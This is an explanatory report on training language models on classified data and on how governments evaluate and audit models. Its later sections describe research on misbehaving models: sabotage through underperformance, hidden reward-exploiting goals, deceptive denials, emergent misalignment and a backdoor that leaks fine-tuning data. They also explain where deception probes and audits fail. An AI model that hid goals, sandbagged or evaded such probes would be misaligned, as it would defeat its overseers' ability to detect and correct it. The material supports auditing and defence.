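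Training makes more sense for skills that a model can't pick up from a few documents, such as recognising an engine from its heat signature or understanding a dialect. The best-known case of a spy agency trying this with a language model comes from Israel.

### The Unit 8200 model

In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had trained a language model on intercepted phone calls and text messages, most of them from Palestinians in the occupied territories. Commercial models of the time handled the formal Arabic of newspapers much better than the dialects people speak on the phone. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors and find patterns across more calls than any staff could listen to.

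Development sped up after the Gaza war began in October 2023, with help from reservists who worked at American technology companies. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that the team tried to gather all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever held, and that the model needed "psychotic amounts" of it. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone had used it in operations. The Israeli military declined to discuss specific tools.

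One person familiar with the unit's AI work told the reporters that such tools could help it monitor human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank, as well as stop attacks. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected that a language model is a guessing machine whose guesses could incriminate people. Most people whose calls were used to train the model were presumably not suspected of anything, and they can't see or correct what it produces about them. A model trained on an agency's files may also repeat the agency's past judgements about those people.

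The dialect problem is a good argument for training on real speech, but that speech doesn't have to come from everyone's private calls. Paid volunteers could record conversations in the same dialects. That would be slower and would miss some slang, but the weights would contain private information about far fewer people.

### Memorisation and extraction

Training pushes a model to give a high probability to each next token in the texts it trains on. If a passage appears often enough, the model can learn it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the passage by querying the model extraction. The chance that the model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

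P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 194 attempts, so a program that asked 500 times would have a 92 percent chance of extracting it. Short secrets are easier to extract. If an informant's surname takes three tokens, at 0.5 each, it will appear in about one answer out of eight. The attacker still has to tell the real name from the invented ones, for example by checking which name the model gives most often.

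In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered over 600 memorised passages of training data from GPT-2. The passages included people's names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document.

Fine-tuning can make memorisation worse because the dataset is small and engineers often train on it several times. In *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), Ramakrishnan and Balaji fine-tuned small models on data with repeated sensitive items, and leakage rose from 0–5 percent to 60–75 percent. Removing near-duplicates and filtering the output eliminated the leaks they tested for. Filters like these work best on secrets with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers, but a sentence with no such form, such as "the depot at the junction is empty", may be just as secret.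 *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), however, concludes that existing defences do not stop extraction from fine-tuned models.

The supplier of an open model could also prepare the theft in advance. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model before a simulated customer fine-tuned it. A special instruction then made the customer's model reproduce questions from its private training data. In a practical setting, the researchers recovered up to 76 percent of 5,000 questions exactly, only by querying the fine-tuned model. The attack is a variant of training-data poisoning. To use it on a model inside a classified network, the supplier would need someone with access to the network to type the instruction.

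There is a mathematical defence called differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. Engineers add noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its simplest form, for any outcome, the guarantee is:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

With ε = 1, including one report in the training data can make any answer at most 2.7 times more likely. But an important secret usually appears in more than one report. If ten reports contain it, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too high to guarantee much protection. Adding enough noise to protect all ten reports would also obscure much of what the agency wanted the model to learn.

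Ovadia and colleagues found that a model learned more facts when its training data repeated them in different words, but repetition also makes secrets easier to extract.

### Why compartments are harder to protect than the border

An agency can keep the public from using a model by running it on an isolated network that only cleared staff can use. Someone could still steal the weights, which contain an imperfect record of the training files, but agencies have long experience of guarding a small number of valuable objects.

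A model trained on classified material could reveal secrets to staff who have a security clearance but aren't approved to see them. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people approved for it, whatever their general clearance. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, raised this problem when the Pentagon's plan came out. According to Engadget's summary, he said the information would probably not become public, but if the whole department used one model, staff could receive answers they had no clearance for.

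*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the data company Unstructured. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret informants about Chinese military technology. But if a model has trained on those reports, the analyst could ask it for the informants' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond says. His company sells an alternative to this kind of training.

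When a model holds compartmented information, the attacker is a colleague who is authorized to use the model all day. The secrets are also hard to isolate inside the model because, as *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, its knowledge is entangled and spread across the network. It has no separate section on China, for example, that could be locked. Compartments also require the model to answer the same question differently depending on who asks, whereas ordinary safety training teaches it to answer or refuse a request regardless of who makes it.

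A model's refusals can also reveal secrets. If an analyst asks for the best meeting place in each of ten towns and the model refuses only for the tenth, the analyst learns that something is going on there. A model could also steer a convoy away from a warehouse because an informant works there, without mentioning the informant. A filter that searches for secret text would not catch this, and a person could recognise the leak only if they already knew the secret.

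Testers can get around that last difficulty by planting fake secrets. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, insert a random code (a "canary") into the training data and then rank it among all the codes it could have been, by how probable the model finds each:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a planted code among all possible codes. With a million possible codes, a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of about 20, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. An agency could plant codes in the training data from every compartment, then ask people not cleared for a compartment to try to extract its codes. Because the codes are meaningless, someone with no access to the real secrets could check the results. The method measures only memorised text, so it would miss a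 secret the model reveals indirectly, such as by routing a convoy around a warehouse.

### Ten compartments, 1,024 sets of permissions

If an agency has ten compartments, and each employee is either approved or not approved for each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of permissions, including having none. With 20 compartments, there would be over a million.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes that people may use a fine-tuned model only if they may see all the data used to fine-tune it. Under that rule, only people with all ten approvals could use a model trained on all ten compartments. A model trained on three compartments would be open to anyone whose permissions include those three, which is true of 128 of the 1,024 possible sets of permissions, or one in eight.

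| Method | Protection | Cost | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, trained to refuse | Weak, because everyone queries weights that hold every secret | One training run | Little |
| One model per compartment | Strong | Ten training runs and ten models to maintain | No model can connect facts from two compartments |
| One model per set of permissions | Strong | Up to 1,024 models | Little |
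| Permission-filtered retrieval | Strong if the labels are right | One model and a well-labelled store | The model doesn't learn dialects or sensor data |
| Separable fine-tuned parts | Strong if the right parts load | Ten small training runs | Parts trained separately may work badly together |

Training a separate model for each compartment is safe but defeats much of the purpose. An analyst cleared for the compartments on missile fuel and shipping would have to query two models, and neither could link a particular ship to the fuel it carries.

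Training a separate model for every set of permissions would fix this, but it would take an impractical amount of training. Ten compartments produce 1,024 possible sets, and each compartment belongs to 512 of them, so engineers would train on its contents 512 times instead of once. If one report turned out to be fabricated, they would have to repair 512 models. In practice an agency uses far fewer sets, since it can't have more than it has employees, but it would need a new model whenever someone received a new combination of approvals. *SecureLLM* (2024) rejects the approach as impractical for the same reason.

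Retrieval avoids the need for a separate model for each combination of compartments because ordinary software checks permissions before the model receives any documents. In German's account, each search covers only documents that the analyst is approved to read, and such systems often erase the exchange when the session ends. An analyst approved for three compartments gets documents from all three, and the model can connect them. If the agency withdraws an analyst's approval, the change takes effect at the next search.

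The filter depends on correct labels, however, and the Pentagon describes its own classification procedures as dysfunctional. In October it announced a pilot that will use AI to manage them (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The pilot could correct many old mistakes, but if the software gives a secret document too low a label, the filter will release it to the wrong people without warning. An analyst who pastes one of the model's answers into a shared briefing may also reveal facts from a compartment that some readers aren't approved for, so the permissions of every recipient matter.

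Separable parts are a compromise. Engineers leave the original weights W alone and train a small add-on for each compartment, usually as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an employee approved for compartments 1, 3 and 7, the software would load:

W + B₁A₁ + B₃A₃ + B₇A₇

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and a typical add-on for it has 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. Ten add-ons can be combined to cover all 1,024 sets, and an add-on that isn't loaded can't reveal anything. But each add-on learned to correct the original model separately, so several loaded together may behave in ways nobody trained them for. *SecureLLM* developed new ways of combining add-ons because models did very badly on questions that spanned several bodies of data. It demonstrated them on one task, translating questions into database queries, which is much tidier than intelligence analysis.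 *Permit* (2026) adds that maintaining separate parts takes a lot of resources as roles and permission levels multiply.

Another design, *DOMBA* (2024), trains two models on different compartments and combines their predicted probabilities using an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If one model gives a secret code name a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.0001, their harmonic mean is about 0.0002. The combined model almost never produces the name, but it still uses wording common to both models. This could be a good way to teach a model an agency's jargon, but it suppresses secrets even for people entitled to them, who would also need retrieval to see them.

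*Permit* and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* instead adjust a shared model's activations while it answers, to keep it on permitted subjects. This takes few resources, but the secrets remain in the weights, and if a method redirects only most forbidden questions, a patient colleague without access could look for the ones it misses.

For most intelligence work, filtered retrieval looks like the best of these options. It protects compartments with software that agencies already know how to inspect, and it is better at supplying facts. Agencies could then reserve add-ons for a few skills where training clearly helps. The Pentagon's plan to begin with unclassified images would test whether training helps, but not whether compartments leak, because commercial satellite images aren't compartmented.

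### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions that didn't involve code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

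About 20 percent of the answers to eight hand-picked questions were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is a fairer estimate of how often an ordinary user would notice the problem.

Two comparison models did not show this change. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not the cause, and the original model seems to have learned something more general about the kind of assistant that would hide them. Another model was trained on examples in which the code was flawed only when the request contained a trigger. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the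 trigger and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it, so it would have passed a normal safety test.

Other groups have found the same effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred good examples reversed it. Developers who look for the problem can therefore probably repair it, at least in the form these experiments produced.

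The effect of training a model on secret files is hard to predict, and no public experiment has used such material. An intelligence archive contains a lot of deception, from cover stories to the approaches officers use to recruit informants, and a model trained to write such things might generalise in the same way. But the computer-security class example suggests that an innocent explanation in the data prevents the effect, and most files make clear that an officer is doing an authorised job.

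Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards as well. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from about 5 percent to over 30 percent. Armed forces may want fewer refusals, since much military work resembles what commercial models are trained to refuse. One of the contract documents The Intercept obtained defined Mission Models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that it was a draft and that the final contract has no such wording. A lower refusal rate can be reasonable when someone chooses it deliberately and tests the result, but an unexpected drop after training on logistics reports is a problem.

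Training on new material can also make a model less accurate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models were slow to learn new facts and, as they learned them, began to make more mistakes about facts they already knew. Similarly, Mezzi and colleagues' fine-tuned model became nearly certain of its answers on one task, though almost all of them were wrong. An agency would need to repeat its tests of general knowledge, calibration and refusals after every round of training, including on subjects the new data didn't mention.

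A model trained on classified material would hold secrets and might behave in ways its trainers didn't intend. Pistillo and colleagues therefore argue that agencies should treat it as a possible insider threat, testing it before they grant it access and monitoring it afterwards as they monitor cleared employees. The researchers acknowledge that most of the model misconduct they cite comes from artificial tests, but the precautions would also catch accidental leaks.

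## What each level of access to a model can show

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing a model before it handles secrets, which requires access to the model. "Government access" can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the weights. The term also doesn't distinguish between evaluation, auditing and operational use. Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it invents a detail when it summarises ten reports. An audit uses tests and records to check claims against a standard. For example, it might check a contractor's claim that no informants' reports went into the training data. Operational use means putting the model to work, as the officer at the road junction did by asking what had changed since midnight.

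Access granted for one purpose is often of little use for another. Officers who query Maven all day seldom learn its error rate, because nobody tells them which answers were wrong. An auditor who wants to know who approved a set of training data may need emails and logs more than access to the model. Evaluators may receive a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to measure how well it can hack. If their agency then keeps that version for its own hacking, it becomes a user of the model as well as an evaluator.

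Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover a whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. By that standard, a government that has only tested a model hasn't audited its developer.

### Seven kinds of access

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the ability to inspect and compute with the weights and activations. Levels of access between the two are also useful, and some important evidence lies outside the model.

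| Access | What it can settle | What it can't settle | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the model fails on the questions asked | Whether it would fail on others | Little beyond ordinary misuse |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How well the released version's safeguards work | A tester misuses or leaks the version |
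| Visible reasoning | Whether a poor answer looks like a refusal or a lack of ability | Whether the written reasoning caused the answer | Rivals train their own models on the reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability | Whether the unmodified model would ever use it | Methods for removing safeguards leak |
| Activations and gradients | Whether the model holds certain information, and which inputs most affect an answer | Whether that information is true | Outsiders reconstruct parts of the model |
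| Full weights | The result of any test that the evaluator can design and run | What the result means, or how the surrounding software behaves | Theft of the whole model |
| Training data and records | Whether particular material went in, and what the developer knew | How the finished model behaves | Trade secrets and private or classified data leak |

A government with a model's full weights but no training records could run every test it can think of and still not know whether the test questions were in the training data.

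Some developers also let evaluators see the probability of each token, which saves a lot of work when testing for rare failures. If a model reveals an informant's name in one answer out of 10,000, a tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the name at least once. With token probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of a particular wording directly. The planted-code test for memorised secrets, described earlier, also depends on these probabilities.

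What evaluators can learn also depends on how much time they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as separate from access to the model and information about it. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A team with full access to the weights for four days may well learn less than a team with ordinary query access for two months.

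### The case against relying on queries

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had only black-box access and limited documentation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument that this was not enough.

Testers who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter, because there are too many to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words. Testers will tend to miss failures that ordinary questions don't trigger, including backdoors. They also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a request for help with a cyberattack fails, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also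 train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, a program can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer, and so improve an attack step by step. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models were developed this way on open models, whose gradients anyone could compute, and then worked on the closed ones too. Fine-tuning can show whether a model still has an ability that safety training seemed to have removed. If a handful of examples brings the ability back, it was still there. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and the developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause.

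A classifier that fails to find information in a model's activations may just be too weak to find it, so Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about one example. In it, an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. They suggest that if no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, this would be stronger evidence against such pandering than any number of sample conversations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists this inference among the inappropriate uses of the method.

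Auditors also have good reason to start with queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice and the access carries fewer risks. Officers may use a model only through filters and a search tool, which an auditor would miss by studying only its activations. That is a reason to test the deployed system as well, but queries won't help with failures that no tester thought to ask about.

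### How to build a probe

Probes are one of the simplest methods that need internals. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates whether some property is present, such as an intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built theirs for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, in roughly these steps:

1. Collect simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
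2. Give the model each statement twice, as if it were the model's own reply. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive person. The words of the statement are the same both times.
3. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the statement, and average them. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't simply learn whether the finished sentence is true.
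4. Fit a weight for each activation, so that the score comes out near 1 after the deceptive instruction and near 0 after the honest one.
5. Test the probe on quite different examples of deception.

The score is:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of fitted weights and b is a constant. This example uses two activations, though real models have thousands per layer. With w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activations (1.2, 0.4) give 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, for a score of 0.82. The activations (0.3, 0.8) give −0.7, for a score of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first.

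Developers who use a probe as an alarm also have to choose the threshold at which it goes off. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose theirs on one set of examples, giving most weight to false alarms, and measured the errors on sets that differed from it.

### How to check a probe, and why it can mislead

A high score on test examples doesn't show that the probe found what its builders wanted. Barez and colleagues describe two further checks.

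The control task trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe scores 90 percent on the real labels and 85 percent on the random ones, the difference (its "selectivity") is only 5 points, and most of its success may come from its capacity to memorise. This is more likely with complicated probes, which can find patterns in noise.

The removal test asks whether the model uses the information. Researchers delete the part of the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes:

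h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) × w

In the example, h·w = 2 and w·w = 5, so h′ = (1.2, 0.4) − 0.4 × (2, −1) = (0.4, 0.8). The new activations give h′·w = 0, so this probe can no longer extract information from them. If the model stops deceiving, the removed information probably contributed to the deception. If its behavior doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may store another copy elsewhere.

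Many probes detect something that merely accompanied deception in their training examples. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play. They measured their own probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, the standard probe averaged 0.69. On one set, in which models under pressure contradicted facts they had learned, it scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

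The best single alternative averaged 0.72. Picking the best probe for each type of deception raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. When they trained a probe on examples from the set it would be tested on, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The information was therefore in the activations, but distribution shift again kept a probe trained on one kind of deception from finding it in another.

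Kramár and colleagues had the same problem with length when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over every token can miss one harmful sentence in a hundred pages. Their new designs, some of which use the highest-scoring token or passage instead, did better, and Google has deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini. Attackers who kept adapting their prompts could still get past the new designs. An intelligence agency would have both problems, since summarizing 179 sources requires a long input and some of the text comes from enemies.

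The best recent result is much stronger. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations covering many kinds of falsehood. They tested them on AI agents that had been given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting the secret work, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. (That model couldn't see the agent's private reasoning, and the researchers left out some leading commercial models because they blocked too many requests.)

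A second experiment tested whether the probe could tell a lie from an honest denial when a reader of the text could not. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it, and the visible conversations had the same structure. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. So it seems that activations can hold evidence of a lie that the answer doesn't.

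Even so, a 3 percent false-alarm rate is high if lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the base-rate formula from earlier gives about 30 false alarms for each lie caught. The probe would be useful for choosing which answers to check, but a flag from it would be a bad reason by itself to discipline a contractor or cancel an operation.

### What auditors found in practice

One direct way to compare levels of access is to plant a secret in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to hide that aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim investigated the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

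This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind matters. The successful teams had two kinds of access that the fourth lacked, and searching the training data was one of the methods that worked. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain some of the difference.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. Models can perform below their ability in a test, so a low score doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do. A team of three or four people prepared five models for a second team of about the same size to investigate. Two of the models underperformed on purpose, and the first team gave the other three odd habits to confuse the investigators.

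| Stage | Time | Methods allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game, simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, prompting | Mostly worked, but missed one underperforming model |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus deception probes | One of five models classified correctly |
| Final game, second phase | 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | Two of five classified correctly |

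In the first phase, the investigators accused all three honest models and missed one of the two guilty ones. The probes pointed to deception in one guilty model, but they also fired on an honest model's habit of using double negatives, and the team couldn't tell which readings to trust. Fine-tuning was more useful, because training on a single correct worked answer from the test restored the full ability of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing the underperformance than at identifying which models had it. Removing it may be enough for a government that wants to know the most a model can do.

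White-box tools have a mixed record in larger comparisons. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 percent. It used a second model to write many openings for documents, which the target model continued without the usual chat format. White-box tools helped a little on the easier models and often lowered the agent's success rate on the harder ones. One that pushed the target model's activations towards "honesty" cut the overall success rate to 22 percent.

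That result is weaker evidence for ordinary access than it seems, because a normal chat product doesn't let users remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply, which is how another of the three best tools worked. A developer can easily provide both options without exposing the weights, so a government negotiating for access should probably ask for them first.

White-box tools should matter most when a model's explanations are no help. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false,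 methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that nobody had trained in. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a line of code because of the names of two variables, and the mistake nearly vanished when the researchers renamed them. An AI agent had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe activations in words or labelled features gave it no advantage over reading the conversation. Their output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one led to the other. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that a tool's usefulness also varies with the fault. All three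 white-box tools it tested helped an auditor find planted racial bias, but one of them made the results worse for age bias.

The evidence supports Casper and colleagues' conclusion better for some kinds of access than for others. Fine-tuning, gradients and training data each seem to give an auditor information that queries can't. Tools that translate activations into words are much less dependable so far, and an auditor using them still needs to question the model well.

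### Do full weights give full understanding?

Someone who holds a model's weights can reproduce every step of its calculation, but this doesn't reveal what any of the several billion multiplications is for. Interpretability, the research field that tries to find out, can explain only a fraction of what models do.

Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for the model, trained to give similar activations, and the stand-in may compute the same result differently. A tool may also label a group of activations "deception" because they occur in deceptive conversations, though they don't affect what the model writes. An analysis that covers 30 percent of a calculation and finds no sign of deception could have missed one in the other 70 percent. They recommend that a report state how much of the calculation it covered and avoid claiming that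 a model contains no deception.

Even very small networks have been difficult to explain. In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how some had learned a kind of algebra called group operations. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. These networks did one well-defined task, and the researchers had every weight. For language models, the amount of computation needed is a further obstacle. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of analysis tool can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a model of 9 billion weights, which is far smaller than the leading ones.

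The weights also leave out much of the system, including the instructions that the operator places before each question, the filters, the search software and the permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component and judging the whole system by it. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, from checks that rely heavily on the company's word to ones that could rule out serious deception by the company. Current practice reaches the first level at best, and they say the top two aren't yet feasible. They also want findings to lapse when the system changes. If the Pentagon replaces the model inside Maven, for example, an audit of the old model provides little evidence about the new one.

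### The same input gives the same activations

More basically, access to a model's internals can't help distinguish a true intelligence picture from a false one if the model receives the same input in both cases, because its activations depend only on its weights and its input. For example, a vision model might label both a missile launcher at one junction and a cement mixer at another as "missile launcher". If the same three reports follow from each label, a language model that receives them will have the same activations in both cases, so no probe can tell the two junctions apart.

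The experiment with the two denials succeeded because one model had been trained to have the hidden goal and the other had not. At the junctions, the difference is in the world, not the model, so a deception probe would correctly classify the model as honest in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately trained their probes to detect statements that the model itself treats as false, which excludes honest mistakes.

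Access to internals can still help an evaluator learn how a model combined its sources. By deleting one report at a time or tracing gradients, the evaluator might find that the model gave a copied report as much weight as the original. But the evaluator needs provenance records to know that the report was a copy, because three independent reports could be worded exactly like three that repeat one source.

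To judge the picture, an evaluator needs the original images and intercepts, their dates, and a later check on what was actually there. The evaluator also needs to know how people use the answer. An error rate that is tolerable when an analyst has an hour to check the photograph may be disastrous when an officer has one minute. Even a perfect understanding of every model in Maven would not have revealed that the building in Minab was a school if the only input was the old database entry.

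### Every copy is another thing to steal

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies the model can use it indefinitely, and nobody can recall the copy. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training, so the developer's safeguards would offer little protection after a theft.

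The risk grows with the number of places that hold a copy. If each site has an annual chance p of a theft and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft among n sites is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site had a 2 percent chance of exposing its copy, an invented figure, ten sites would have an 18 percent chance of exposing at least one. The sites are unlikely to be equally secure or fully independent. One badly run site could account for most of the total risk, and a flaw in software that they all use could expose every copy at once. Still, a government that asks for its own copy is asking the developer to rely on the government's security as well.

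Evaluators can do a lot without their own copy of the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and evaluators send in the calculations they want to run. They could develop a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, logs of everything an evaluator does, and access only to what the task requires.

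The interface needs limits because activations can reveal weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to give y = Wx. If an evaluator can see both x and y for a step with 4,096 inputs, they can solve for every weight using 4,096 sufficiently different examples. A developer can prevent this by returning only a probe's final score, or by restricting how many raw activations leave its premises. Each restriction also rules out some tests, and someone other than the developer should be able to settle disputes about the restrictions.

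Secure on-site inspection avoids more of these compromises. Evaluators work with the full weights at the developer's site, in a room from which they can't take data. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site inspection is slower and more expensive than remote access, and evaluators depend on the developer's machines. They should also compare a hash of the model's weights with a hash of the version in use, to confirm that they have the right model.

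An intelligence agency's test questions may be secret too. For example, an agency that wants to know whether a model can interpret signals from a certain radar may not want to show the recordings to the developer. It can send cleared staff and its own sealed equipment to the developer, or it can bring the model into a classified facility, which usually means making another copy. If the model is already running on a classified network for operational use, and the contract lets the agency examine the model's internals, the agency could test it there without making a new copy, though more people would have access to the existing one.

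## The access governments have in 2026

An agency that wants to fine-tune a commercial model or read its activations needs the developer's cooperation. In the United States, it gets it through agreements that developers are formally free to refuse. CAISI, a small civilian centre in the Commerce Department, leads the government's testing alongside the NSA, a spy agency that also uses the models for its own work. The government's published texts refer to "models" and "access" but never to weights or activations.

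### The CAISI agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

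CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can therefore measure how much a model would help a hacker if it never refused. The NIST document also says that evaluators from other agencies may take part and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

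By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Some were on models that were still unreleased. NIST gave no breakdown, so the 40 could include both two-month studies and three-day checks. Charnock and colleagues argue that short evaluations often miss all but the obvious weaknesses.

Later in May, Reuters found that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

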